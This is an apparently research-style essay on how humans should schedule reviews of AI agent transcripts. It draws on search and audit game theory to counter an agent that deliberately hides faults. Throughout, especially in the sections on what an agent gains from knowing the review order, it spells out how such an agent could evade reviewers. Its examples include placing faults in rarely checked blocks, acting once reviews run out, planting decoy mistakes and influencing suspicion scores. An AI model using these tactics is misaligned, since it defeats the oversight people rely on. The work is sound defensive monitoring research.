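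Later work suggests that the practical effect on software is small. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 sets of code changes on GitHub, where reviewers see files in alphabetical order. Of the files in first position, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in 30th position. The correlation between position and later bugs was only 0.02. This is weak evidence either way, because the positions were not random and they counted a file as buggy if the next change to it was part of a bug fix, a definition that covered more than half of all files.

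If attention fades at the same rate whatever the reviewer is reading, that is one more reason to put the blocks with the highest $pq/t$ first, and a reason to take a break before an important late block.

Whether a reviewer catches a fault may also depend on what they have just seen. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, some of the agent's mistakes made the tests fail visibly. Participants who met a silent defect in the next task fixed it 12 times out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it 1 time out of 11. This is weak evidence that finding a fault makes people briefly more alert, because the second figure comes from just six people and, overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

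### Whether to show reviewers the suspicion scores

A reviewer who knows that a program rates a block as 80% likely to be faulty may judge it differently. No experiment seems to have tested the effect of showing the number alone, but several have tested related kinds of help.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 reviews that developers wrote from scratch with 24 that started from a ChatGPT review of the same programs. ChatGPT had found 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from its review found a median of 50%, the same as those without it, and saved no time. They also tended to comment on the places ChatGPT had pointed to, and together covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers working alone. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their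 own.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that marked which of a task's requirements a web agent had met and listed the assumptions it had made. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were right, with and without the display. When they correctly rejected an answer, they took 230 seconds with the display and 271 without it. Accuracy hardly changed (77% with the display, 73% without). But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it. The display showed a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly reported a requirement as met, which may have contributed to the higher confidence.

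Some kinds of help do seem to let reviewers find more errors. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a research paper written by an AI agent and gave eight people an hour each to find them. The four who could question an "audit agent" about the work found 3.5 planted errors on average, and the other four found 0.25. With such small groups, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Only the first group had the agent's full research records, so some of the benefit may have come from those.

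On this evidence, I would use the scores to set the review order but hide them and any explanations until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The order still hints at which blocks are suspect, but less strongly than a written explanation of what is wrong.

People who label transcripts for research often start from a model's suggestions instead. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), whose failed runs averaged 73 messages, Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed where the errors might be, and annotators had to verify each proposal and could reject it. Only one person labelled each run, so the labels can't show how much the proposals influenced the annotators. If a team uses such labels to calibrate a judge, the judge may look more accurate than it is.

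### Testing one order against another

No published trial seems to have assigned human reviewers of agent transcripts to different review orders and compared what they found. The closest studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' and *AgentStepper* (2026), compare displays or tools. In *AgentStepper*, twelve people used a debugging tool to locate bugs. A team that wants to know whether a clever order is worth the effort will have to run its own test.

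One obstacle is knowing the right answer. *DiLLS* (2026), another study of people diagnosing agent failures, mentions the difficulty of providing a ground truth for their conclusions. Planting the faults solves this:

1. Collect transcripts of work that someone has already verified, and divide them into blocks.
2. Plant one fault in most of them and leave the rest alone, to measure false alarms. Put the faults in different blocks about as often as real faults occur there, since a test with every fault in the last block would favour whichever order starts at the end.
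3. Rerun the agent from the planted fault onwards. Otherwise the later steps won't match it, and the mismatch will give it away.
4. Assign the transcripts to orders at random. Each reviewer should use every order, on different transcripts and in a varying sequence, because people improve with practice. (Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results.)
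5. Give every review the same number of minutes, including any time spent finding out what happened in earlier blocks. In *Counsel* (2026), people took 20 to 30 minutes per transcript to review errors flagged by AI judges, so 30 minutes is a reasonable start.
6. Count a fault as found only if the reviewer names the right block and describes what is wrong.

The same test gives an estimate of $q$. Count only the reviews in which someone opened the faulty block. If reviewers caught 14 faults out of 20, the estimate $\hat q$ is 0.70. A standard 95% interval, due to Wilson, is

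$$\frac{\hat q + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$, this runs from 0.48 to 0.85. The earlier questions about the forecast depended on whether $q$ was above 0.6 and above 0.75, and this range is too wide to settle either. Even 56 out of 80 would leave a range of 0.59 to 0.79. A team should therefore try its plan with values from both ends of the range and see whether the order changes.

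It is also worth calculating what the test is likely to find before running it. Here is the chance of finding the forecast's fault in 30 minutes, which is enough for six step checks, if $q = 0.5$:

| Order | Blocks checked | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Highest $pq/t$ next | 7, 7, 6, 4, 5, 8 | 55% |
| Most suspect first, each block once | 7, 6, 4, 5, 8, 3 | 47.5% |
| Random, each block once | Any six | 37.5% |
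| Front to back | 1 to 6 | 25% |

A team would need about 38 reviews for each order, or 19 hours of reviewing per order, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first and last rows at the 5% significance level. The difference between the first two rows is much smaller and would take about 690 reviews per order to detect. Most teams can therefore find out whether to stop reading front to back, but not whether the index beats a simple ranked list.

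The index's small lead over the ranked list comes entirely from the second look at block 7. If the reviewer catches only 18% of what they missed the first time, as in the earlier example, the lead shrinks from 7.5 points to about 1. Going through the ranked list once is then nearly as good and much simpler.

A reviewer who reads front to back already knows what happened before each block, while one who starts at block 7 has to find out. The table leaves out this advantage. But even if jumping around doubled the time for each check, the first order would still find the fault 40% of the time, compared with 25% for front to back. The case for front to back is stronger when the reviewer has little idea where the fault is, because then no ranking is good enough to justify jumping around.

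The estimate of $q$ from such a test is probably too high for everyday work, because reviewers who know that someone has planted faults will look harder than usual. Fregnan and colleagues avoided this by not mentioning the defects until the review was over. A team can do something similar by occasionally planting a fault in the normal queue, with the reviewers' general consent, and removing it before anyone uses the work.

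## What an agent gains from knowing the order of review

Suppose an agent knows the review plan and deliberately puts one fault in the eight-block forecast. A step check of the faulty block always reveals the fault, and the reviewer has time for two checks. A reviewer who always opens the two most suspect blocks, 7 and 6, finds 60% of the faults that occur by chance but none that this agent places, because the agent can put its fault in any of the other six blocks. A reviewer who picks two blocks at random finds 25% of faults, regardless of which blocks they are in.

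If the reviewer keeps checking until the fault turns up, the agent can only delay discovery. An agent that knows the order can put the fault in the last block, which the reviewer reaches on the eighth check. If the order is random, the reviewer finds the fault in 4.5 checks on average. But a random order is slower for ordinary mistakes, which the ranked order finds in 2.7 checks on average. At five minutes a check, the difference is about nine minutes.

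### The box search game

These numbers come from a game that, according to Lidbetter, Bram introduced in 1963. A hider puts an object in one of $n$ boxes, and a searcher opens boxes until finding it. Opening box $j$ takes $t_j$ minutes and reveals the object, if it is there, with probability $q_j$. The searcher tries to minimize the expected search time, and the hider tries to maximize it. The value of the game is the expected time that each side can guarantee whatever the other does.

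A natural plan for the hider is the equalizing strategy, which uses box $j$ with probability

$$p_j = \frac{t_j/q_j}{\sum_i t_i/q_i}$$

This makes $p_jq_j/t_j$, the previous section's index for chance faults, the same for every box, so the searcher has no reason to start with any particular one. An agent that follows this plan favours blocks that are slow to check and blocks where reviewers tend to miss faults.

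If all the boxes are alike and the searcher never misses, the proof that this is the hider's best plan is short. With eight blocks:

- Suppose the agent picks a block at random. Whatever order the reviewer uses, the fault is equally likely to be in the first, second or any later block of that order, so finding it takes an average of $(1 + 2 + \dots + 8)/8 = 4.5$ checks. The reviewer can't do better.
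- Suppose the reviewer picks a starting block at random and works forward, going from block 8 back to block 1. Wherever the fault is, the reviewer is equally likely to reach it at the first, second or any later check, so the average is again 4.5. The agent can't do better either.

The value is therefore 4.5 checks, or $(n+1)/2$ in general.

When blocks take different times to review, the reviewer should pick the starting block with probability proportional to its review time, then go round as before. Suppose block 7 takes 25 minutes and the other seven take 5 minutes each. If every block is equally likely to come first, an agent can put the fault in block 7 and delay its discovery for 42.5 minutes on average. If the reviewer starts with block 7 with probability 25/60 and with each other block with probability 5/60, the average is 36.7 minutes wherever the fault is.

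The same plans work if the reviewer can miss faults with equal probability in every block. With equal times, the value becomes $n/q - (n-1)/2$ checks. For $q = 0.5$ and eight blocks, this is 12.5, compared with 16 if the reviewer repeatedly reads front to back and the agent uses block 8. Keeping the order unpredictable saves 3.5 checks, the same as when $q = 1$.

An agent that places more than one fault takes a bigger risk if finding one is enough to reject the work. Two random checks have a 46% chance of finding at least one of two faults. Finding both takes six checks on average, and Lidbetter shows that the reviewer can't lower that average by adapting the order to what the search has revealed.

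### When a fixed order is good enough

Instead of randomizing over eight starting points, the reviewer can toss a single coin to decide whether to read front to back or back to front. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) prove in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* that this is enough when the boxes are equal. Block 3, for example, comes third or sixth, so its average position is 4.5, the same as every other block's.

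Sometimes even the coin is unnecessary. If $q = 0.5$, the reviewer can read the blocks once from back to front and then repeatedly from front to back. Ruckle showed in 1991 that this order is optimal. For block $i$ of eight, the expected number of checks is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(9 - i) + \sum_{k=2}^{\infty} \frac{8(k-1) + i}{2^k} = 12.5$$

The $i$ cancels, so an agent that knows the whole order gains nothing from it. Bui and colleagues argue that where such a fixed order exists, it is better than a random one, because decision makers find it hard to justify choosing at random when lives may be at stake. No such order exists when detection is very reliable. For two equal boxes, Ruckle found that none exists once $q$ reaches 0.8, because a search that opens one box first is too likely to end there, so the hider uses the other box.

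These shortcuts are safe only if the review continues until the reviewer finds the fault. With two checks, the coin toss leads to either blocks 1 and 2 or blocks 8 and 7, so an agent that hides the fault in any of the middle four blocks is never caught. Starting at a random block still gives a 25% chance of catching the agent, because each block belongs to two of the eight possible pairs. The choice between these "optimal" plans therefore matters a great deal when the reviewer has a small budget.

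### Blocks where faults are easy to miss

The equalizing strategy can fail when detection probabilities differ. In Lidbetter's example, the reviewer notices a fault half the time in box A and 15 times out of 16 in box B, and both boxes take equally long to check. Under the equalizing strategy, the agent puts the fault in A 65% of the time. The reviewer's best replies are to repeat the sequence ABAAA or BAAAA, or to mix the two. Under either sequence, a fault in A takes longer to find on average than a fault in B. With ABAAA, which finds a fault in A sooner than BAAAA does, the averages are 2.53 checks for A and 2.33 for B. The agent therefore gains by choosing A more often, and its best plan is to choose A 79% of the time.

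The gain is small, from 2.46 to 2.49 checks, but the equalizing strategy's failure is mathematically awkward because it can occur even when the boxes are similar. A 1978 theorem by Roberts and Gittins implies that the strategy isn't optimal for two boxes with detection probabilities of 0.5 and about 0.526. Lidbetter considers a general formula unrealistic. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) calculates the strategies numerically instead, and the searcher never needs to mix more than $n$ sequences.

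A reviewer with a limited budget has an easier calculation and more to gain from it. Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2018), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, describe a game in which the searcher picks a set of places that fits the budget and wants the highest chance of a capture. It generalizes a model of predators and prey by Gal and Casas. Suppose the reviewer has two checks and finds only a quarter of the faults in block 6, where a leaky evaluation split is hard to recognize, but all of those elsewhere:

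| How the reviewer picks two blocks | Chance of checking block 6 | Chance of finding a fault in block 6 | Chance of finding a fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks equally likely | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Probability proportional to $1/q$ | 73% | 18% | 18% |

The second plan triples the worst case. It checks blocks with a low detection probability more often, because the agent knows the reviewer's weak spots. For chance faults, a low detection probability was a reason to check a block later.

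### How dependencies limit the choice of order

Randomizing the order of review can protect the reviewer only if several orders are possible. If the reviewer could judge each block only after verifying all the earlier ones, only one order would be possible. A two-check review would then never reach block 8, so the agent could exploit that block without any risk from the review. The forecast's map is nearly a chain of this kind.

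Fokkink, Lidbetter and Végh (2018), in *On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling*, solve the game for dependency maps that one can build by repeatedly placing parts one after another or side by side. The value is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(S) + \Phi\right)$$

where $f(S)$ is the cost of checking everything. $\Phi$ is what it would cost to reach the fault directly, prerequisites included, averaged over the places where the agent's best plan puts it. With eight blocks that each take one check:

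| Constraints on the order | Checks until discovery | Chance of finding the fault in two checks |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of eight | 8 | 0% |
| Two separate chains of four | 6 | 0% |
| Four separate chains of two | 5 | 25% |
| None | 4.5 | 25% |

In the first three rows, the agent puts the fault at the end of a chain. With two chains of four, for instance, reaching the fault directly takes four checks, so $V = (8 + 4)/2 = 6$.

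Step checks move the reviewer from the top row to the bottom one because they take each block's inputs as given, so the reviewer can run them in any order. They catch a placed fault because the fault has to originate in some block, and the step check on that block will fail. The reviewer still has to spend time finding out what the inputs were. The game also covers only faults that at least one of the available checks can reveal.

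For more complicated maps, the exact solution may be too hard to find, but Fokkink and colleagues prove that any order that respects the constraints takes at most twice as long, in the worst case, as the best random plan. Hellerstein and colleagues have a fast method that handles arbitrary constraints, though its guarantee for the searcher is the same factor of 2. Neither result helps a reviewer who must stop after two checks, when a bad order can reduce the chance of discovery from 25% to zero.

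### A public policy with a secret draw

The reviewer doesn't have to keep the policy secret. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each record, and the employee learns these probabilities before choosing the most profitable violation. The hospital hides only the random draw that decides which records it audits. The paper compares this to cryptography, where a method should remain secure even if everyone knows how it works.

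Write $p_i$ for the chance that the reviewer finds a fault in block $i$, $g_i$ for what the agent gains from an undiscovered fault there, and $x$ for the penalty if the reviewer finds it. In a simple version of the model, the agent compares

$$(1 - p_i)\,g_i - p_i\,x$$

across all blocks, and the reviewer sets the probabilities to make the largest of these as small as possible. Suppose there is no penalty, the reviewer has two perfect checks, and a fault in block 6 would gain the agent 2 while a fault anywhere else would gain it 1. Checking every block with probability 25% lets the agent expect 1.5 from block 6. Checking block 6 with probability 60% and each of the others with probability 20% brings the agent's best option down to 0.8.

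The reviewer still has to use these percentages to pick two blocks. One simple way is to lay the eight probabilities end to end, forming a line of length 2, and pick a random point in the first half. The reviewer then checks the block at that point and the block exactly 1 further along. This gives each block its intended probability and never picks the same block twice.

The draw is harder when some reviewers can't check some blocks. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014) show in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* which probabilities remain possible. For any group of targets that only certain auditors can check, the probabilities must add up to no more than the number of those auditors. Suppose two people have one check each, and only one of them understands blocks 5, 6 and 7. The best plan in the earlier example with the hard-to-recognize split gave these three blocks a total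 probability of 1.09, which is now over the limit of 1. The best the pair can guarantee falls only from 18% to 17%.

With a penalty, the reviewer may prevent faults as well as find them. If every block has a 25% chance of a check and every undiscovered fault gains the agent 1, a penalty of 3 makes the agent's expected gain from a fault zero. The reviewer should check slightly more often than this break-even rate, as an example in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows. In the paper's model, people may misreport their circumstances to get a benefit, and when honesty and lying are equally attractive, they choose whichever is worse for the auditor. The break-even audit probability in the example is also 25%. The auditor's worst-case payoff is 0.25 at exactly that probability and nearly 1.9 just above it.

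Das and colleagues' method also sets audit probabilities so that the profitable lies become equally, or nearly equally, attractive. The auditor gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of claims before adjusting the probabilities, provided that no single person can noticeably change that pattern and that penalties don't grow proportionally faster than benefits. This is an argument for announcing fixed rates when a team has thousands of transcripts from many independent agents. It doesn't apply well when one agent writes all the transcripts, because that agent can change the pattern by itself.

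### Reviewing the same agent every week

An agent that sees which of its runs people review can learn something from each review. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends a game by Dresher in which an inspector spreads $m$ inspections over $n$ periods. Suppose the agent writes a forecast each week for eight weeks, and the reviewer can check two of them in full. The agent wants to commit one fault without being caught, and it knows after each week whether a review took place.

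If an agent that is discovered loses only the opportunity, the reviewer should make all 28 pairs of weeks equally likely. The agent then succeeds 75% of the time, no more than if it couldn't see the reviews at all. It can act in the first week, or wait until both reviews are over and then act safely. Waiting fails if the second review falls in week 8, which happens 25% of the time.

If discovery costs the agent $b$ times what a success would gain it, the reviewer should hold reviews back for later weeks more often. The agent's expected gain from one planned fault, with a success counted as 1, is

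$$\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i}}$$

For $b = 3$ this is $21/61 = 0.34$. Von Stengel shows that if the reviewer commits to this plan in advance, the agent behaves while reviews remain and misbehaves once they have run out. The reviewer then never catches a violation, but the agent still has a 34% chance of getting a safe week.

The weakness is the fixed number of reviews. If the reviewer instead reviewed each week with an independent 25% probability, no week would be safe, and a penalty slightly above 3 would remove the incentive. The reviewer would still average two reviews per eight-week period, but the number would vary, and 10% of periods would have none. Von Stengel mentions fixing an overall frequency, rather than a number of inspections, as a possible extension of the model.

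In the original plan, the reviewer's best probabilities don't depend on how many faults the agent intends to commit or has already got away with, as long as the penalty is proportional to the gain. The reviewer can therefore follow the plan without knowing what happened in the weeks nobody checked.

### Can the agent learn the order, or change it?

An agent may know the review policy, from published documents or past reviews, without knowing the result of the draw. If the reviewer makes the draw after the run has ended, the agent can't learn the result in time to use it. The risk that it will is greater when reviews take place during the run. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (2026) considers a hider who learns part of the seeker's route and can move at a penalty. When the seeker's best route is fixed, the leak gives the hider no advantage, since the hider could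 already predict the route.

When the reviewer checks blocks in a random order, the damage from a leak depends on how the reviewer randomizes. Suppose the agent learns only which block the reviewer will check first. If the reviewer starts at a random block and goes round in a fixed order, the agent can work out the rest of the route. It can then place the fault in the last block, where a two-check review misses it and a longer review finds it only on the eighth check. If the reviewer shuffles all eight blocks, the agent can avoid only the first. Two checks still have a $1/7$ (14%) chance of finding the fault, and an open-ended search takes five checks on average. Shuffling is the safer choice because the two methods are equally good when nothing leaks.

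Suspicion scores raise a different problem, because the agent writes the text from which they are calculated. If it can predict the scores, a ranking by suspicion is just another known order, and if it can influence them, it partly controls what the reviewer opens. Scores from a judge that the agent can't predict are more useful, since the resulting order looks partly random to the agent. *Search Games with Predictions* (2024) treats a score as a hint that the fault is in a certain set of boxes, which may be wrong. It looks for search plans that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan does better when the hint is right without doing worse when it is wrong. (The next section covers schedules that mix ranked and random checks.)

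### Do penalties deter an agent?

Larger penalties help in Das and colleagues' model. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve the audit probabilities, people behave as before, and the audits cost less. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, reach a less comfortable result. In their game, one language model solves problems and another decides whether to audit the answers, and training rewards each for its own results. At equilibrium,

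$$P(\text{audit}) = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}, \qquad P(\text{solver behaves}) = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}$$

Here $\Omega$ is what the solver gains from misbehaving, and $r_A - r_M$ is what it loses if an audit exposes it. The auditor gains $r_{\text{catch}}$ for a correct catch, and loses $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit and $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm.

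Suppose $\Omega = 1$ and the solver loses 4 if exposed. The auditor then checks 25% of answers. If the auditor's three rewards are 10, 1 and 2, the solver behaves 75% of the time. Doubling the solver's loss to 8 halves the audit rate to 12.5% but doesn't change how often the solver behaves, because that depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the solver behaved more often, auditing would no longer be worthwhile and the auditor would stop.

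The two results differ because Das and colleagues' auditor commits to its audit rates, while Agarwal and colleagues' auditor checks only as much as is currently worthwhile. A team that raises penalties and then lets reviewers skip checks because they rarely find problems is acting like the second auditor. It would do better to set the audit rate in advance and keep to it even when reviewers find no problems for a long time.

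It is also unclear what it means to penalize a language model. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. Their definition doesn't assume that the model reasons about rewards, so an agent could learn to exploit a review order without planning to. If training rewards work in which nobody found faults, and reviewers always skip the same blocks, faults in those blocks will tend to persist.

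Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of their game by training models based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on programming problems. A separate program kept adjusting the rewards as the solver and auditor adapted to each other. This reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternative, and by 32% on a separate coding benchmark compared with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. These are good results for training, but they don't show that the threat of rejection influences an agent already in use. A model whose weights no longer change can't learn from a penalty, so a reviewer of such an agent should plan around the chance of finding the fault and not rely on deterrence.

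## Combining targeted checks with random ones

A reviewer who always opens the two most suspect blocks in the forecast catches 60% of honest mistakes but none of the faults planted by an agent that knows the plan. Opening two blocks at random catches 25% of each kind. The reviewer seldom knows which kind to expect, so it makes sense to look for a schedule that does reasonably well against both.

### A minimum chance for every block

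One such schedule gives every block at least a chance $m$ of being checked and spends the rest of the budget on the most suspect blocks. With two checks, the eight blocks' chances must add up to 2, and the minimums account for $8m$ of that. As before, we assume that there is exactly one fault and that a step check on its block always reveals it.

Block 7 is the most suspect, so it gets the first share of what is left. Raising its chance from $m$ to 1 takes $1 - m$, which leaves $2 - 8m - (1 - m) = 1 - 7m$. That goes to block 6, whose chance becomes $1 - 6m$. The other six blocks hold 0.40 of the fault probability between them and stay at $m$. The share of chance faults that the reviewer catches is therefore

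$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.20\,(1 - 6m) + 0.40\,m = 0.6 - 0.8m$$

At $m = 1/7$, block 6 has fallen to the minimum too. A higher minimum then has to come out of block 7, whose chance is $2 - 7m$, and the share becomes

$$0.40\,(2 - 7m) + 0.60\,m = 0.8 - 2.2m$$

At $m = 1/4$, all eight blocks are equally likely to be reviewed, so the selection is completely random. An agent that knows each block's chance of review will put its fault in a block with the lowest chance, so the reviewer catches it with probability $m$.

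| Minimum $m$ | Block 7 | Block 6 | Each other block | Chance faults caught | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 70% | 5% | 56% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 40% | 10% | 52% | 10% |
| 0.125 | 100% | 25% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1/7 | 100% | 14% | 14% | 49% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

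Up to $m = 1/7$, each extra point of protection against planted faults reduces detection of chance faults by 0.8 points. Beyond that, it reduces detection by 2.2 points. The schedule at $m = 1/7$ is also simple, since the reviewer always opens the top suspect and then picks the second block at random from the other seven.

A simpler-looking compromise is to toss a coin before each review to choose between a fully targeted review and a fully random one. This gives the least-checked blocks a $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ chance of being checked, but it catches only $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.425$ of chance faults, compared with 0.50 for the schedule with the same minimum. Both plans average 1.25 checks on blocks 7 and 6 combined, but the coin toss catches less because it splits them evenly, at 0.625 each, although block 7 is twice as likely to be faulty. If the two blocks were equally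 likely to be faulty, the plans would do equally well.

### How large the minimum should be

Suppose a share $s$ of all faults are planted. Raising $m$ by one point catches $s$ more points of planted faults and loses $0.8(1 - s)$ points of chance faults, so it is worthwhile only if $s$ is above 44%. Raising $m$ beyond $1/7$ is worthwhile only if $s$ is above 69%. Few teams will believe that nearly half of their agent's faults are planted, but a planted fault may do much more damage than an average chance fault. If it does ten times as much, the thresholds fall to 7% and 18%.

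The curve consists of two straight lines, so the best minimum for any particular $s$ is 0, $1/7$ or $1/4$. A reviewer without a good estimate of $s$ could reasonably choose $1/7$, which gives more than half the protection of a fully random review and still catches about four fifths of the chance faults that full targeting would.

The minimum also helps when the suspicion scores are wrong. In the earlier case where the true probabilities are roughly the reverse of the reviewer's (0.40 for block 1 and 0.02 for block 7), opening blocks 7 and 6 catches 5% of chance faults, while the schedule with $m = 1/7$ catches 16%. This is a reason to keep some random checks even for an agent nobody suspects of misconduct.

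### Drawing the checks

To give every block at least a 12.5% chance of being checked, the reviewer needs only an eight-sided die. The reviewer checks block 7 first, then rolls the die and checks the block with that number. If the die shows 7, the reviewer checks block 6 instead, which raises block 6's chance to 25%.

For less convenient numbers, the reviewer can use the previous section's method and lay the chances end to end on a line, pick a random point in the first stretch of length 1, and check the block there and the block exactly 1 further along. The reviewer needs to shuffle the blocks first. If all eight blocks have a 25% chance and stay in their usual order, block 1 is always checked with block 5, block 2 with block 6, and so on. An agent that plants two faults can put them in blocks 1 and 5, and the reviewer then finds at least one only 25% of the time, compared with 46% if the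 blocks are shuffled.

Blocks where a fault would do more harm should have a higher minimum. Let $h_i$ be the harm from an undiscovered fault in block $i$, and let $u$ be the most expected harm from a planted fault that the team will accept. The minimum then has to satisfy $(1 - m_i)\,h_i \le u$, so

$$m_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{u}{h_i}\right)$$

Das and colleagues use a more general formula for the chance of auditing a claim, $(\text{gain} - u)/\text{penalty}$. It matches this one if harm stands in for the agent's gain and an agent that is caught loses what it would have gained. In both versions, claims or blocks with less than $u$ at stake need no random checks.

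Suppose a fault in block 6 would do harm of 2 and a fault anywhere else harm of 1. With an equal minimum of 0.10 for every block, block 6 has a 40% chance of a check, and an agent that plants its fault there causes expected harm of $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. Setting $u = 0.9$ raises the minimum for block 6 to 0.55 and leaves the others at 0.10. To make room, block 7's chance of a check drops from 100% to 85%. The worst-case expected harm falls by a quarter, to 0.9, which seems worth the drop in the share of chance faults caught from 52% to 49%.

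If reviewers sometimes miss faults, the minimum should apply to the chance of finding a fault, so blocks where faults are easy to miss need more checks.

### Keeping the draw honest

The calculation assumes that nobody can respond to the draw. In practice, this takes some care:

1. Save the finished transcript and its files where the agent can't change them, and record a hash of each file (a short code that changes if anyone edits it).
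2. Divide the transcript into blocks, calculate the suspicion scores and write down each block's chance of a check.
3. Only then make the draw, using a source of random numbers that the agent can't read or predict.
4. Log the chances, the draw and every verdict.
5. Make all the checks in the draw, even if the first one finds a fault.
6. If any check finds a fault, start a targeted follow-up, with time set aside for it.

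The log is partly a guard against reviewers redrawing. Block 6 is hard to judge, and a tired reviewer might draw again when it comes up. Even one redraw per review would cut the block's chance of being checked from 14% to 2% at $m = 1/7$.

The log also lets the team correct the bias in its fault records. When $m$ is 0.125, reviewers open block 1 in one transcript out of eight, so each fault they find there should count as eight, while a fault in block 7 counts as one. This gives an unbiased estimate of where faults occur as long as reviewers sometimes open every block, though the estimate is noisy for blocks they rarely open.

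The fifth rule guards against decoys. If reviewers send work back as soon as they find one fault, an agent could leave an obvious mistake in block 7, fix it on request, and keep a serious fault in block 1 that nobody has looked for.

The follow-up should depend on where the fault was. Suppose 10% of faulty forecasts contain a planted fault, which is equally likely to be in any of the seven blocks at the minimum. A fault in block 6 is then planted with a probability of only 7%, because honest mistakes are common there. For block 1 the probability is

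$$\frac{0.10/7}{0.10/7 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 0.44$$

After finding a fault in an unlikely place, the reviewer should read the agent's reasoning around it and probably open the same block in the agent's other recent transcripts.

### Ordering alerts when the attacker knows the policy

Hospitals have a similar problem on a much larger scale. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open medical records about 1.8 million times on a working day and software raises more than 30,000 alerts about possible snooping. Privacy officers can investigate only a small fraction of these alerts. An employee who knows which types they investigate first can snoop on a patient whose record would trigger a different type.

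In Yan and colleagues' model, as in the earlier audit game, attackers see the auditor's policy before they act (a Stackelberg game). The auditor chooses a time limit for each alert type and the probabilities of checking the types in different orders. Each potential attacker then picks a record to open, or decides not to attack. The chance of catching an attack that triggers an alert of type $t$ is approximately the average of $n_t/Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is the number of type $t$ alerts that day and $n_t$ is the number the auditor checks.

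The caps matter because the number of alerts varies from day to day. Suppose the auditor has time for ten alerts and starts with type A. On a day with 20 alerts of type A and eight of type B, an auditor without caps investigates half of type A and none of type B. A cap of six on type A leaves four checks for type B, so each type A alert has a 30% chance of being investigated and each type B alert has a 50% chance. In a transcript, a cap would keep one bad command's error messages from using up the whole budget.

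Finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the auditor can use only one order, because choosing the caps is as hard as the knapsack problem (picking the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit). Yan and colleagues therefore use approximations. One procedure starts with a single order and keeps adding orders that improve the mixture. Another starts with generous caps and shrinks them as long as this helps. On a small artificial problem with four alert types, the two procedures together came within about 1% of the optimum on average while trying only 2.5% of the possible caps. The optimum at each of ten budgets mixed four of the 24 possible orders, so an auditor may not need many orders to be unpredictable enough.

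They then tested the method on two real datasets. One came from 28 working days of Vanderbilt's access logs, from which they sampled 50 employees and 50 patients, with seven types of alert such as a shared surname or home address. The other was a public set of 1,000 German credit applications with five types of alert. They compared their policies with three simpler ones:

- a fixed order that starts with the alerts whose violations would do the most damage
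- random orders, with caps taken from their own method
- random caps, with the best mixture of orders for those caps

The optimized mixture did better than all three alternatives on both datasets. The fixed order tended to do very badly because attackers could see what the auditor would leave until last. Random orders also did substantially worse than the mixture on the hospital data at most budgets, which suggests that unpredictability isn't enough if the auditor ignores what is at stake.

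On the hospital data, the auditor's loss fell to zero once the budget covered about a fifth of an average day's alerts, because every potential attacker gave up. That result depends on numbers Yan and colleagues chose, a penalty of 15 for getting caught and gains of 10 to 27 for an undetected attack. It also assumes that attackers respond rationally to penalties. The comparison with fixed orders seems more relevant to agents, since an agent that isn't deterred by any penalty can still avoid the blocks that reviewers check first.

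### How far to trust a forecast

The schedules above are for a reviewer who must stop after two checks. If the reviewer can continue until the fault is found, *Search Games with Predictions* gives the exact trade-off between trusting a hint and guarding against a wrong one. A plan's consistency, $c$, is its worst average search time if the hint is right, and its robustness, $r$, is its worst average search time whether or not the hint is right, so lower values are better for both.

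Suppose the hint is that the fault is in block 6 or 7, and every check takes equally long and never misses. The best plans all satisfy

$$2c + 6r = 36$$

with $c$ between 1.5 and 4.5 checks. A reviewer who always starts with the two hinted blocks needs 1.5 checks on average if the hint is right and 5.5 if it is wrong. A reviewer who ignores the hint needs 4.5 either way. Trusting the hint therefore saves three checks when it is right and costs one when it is wrong.

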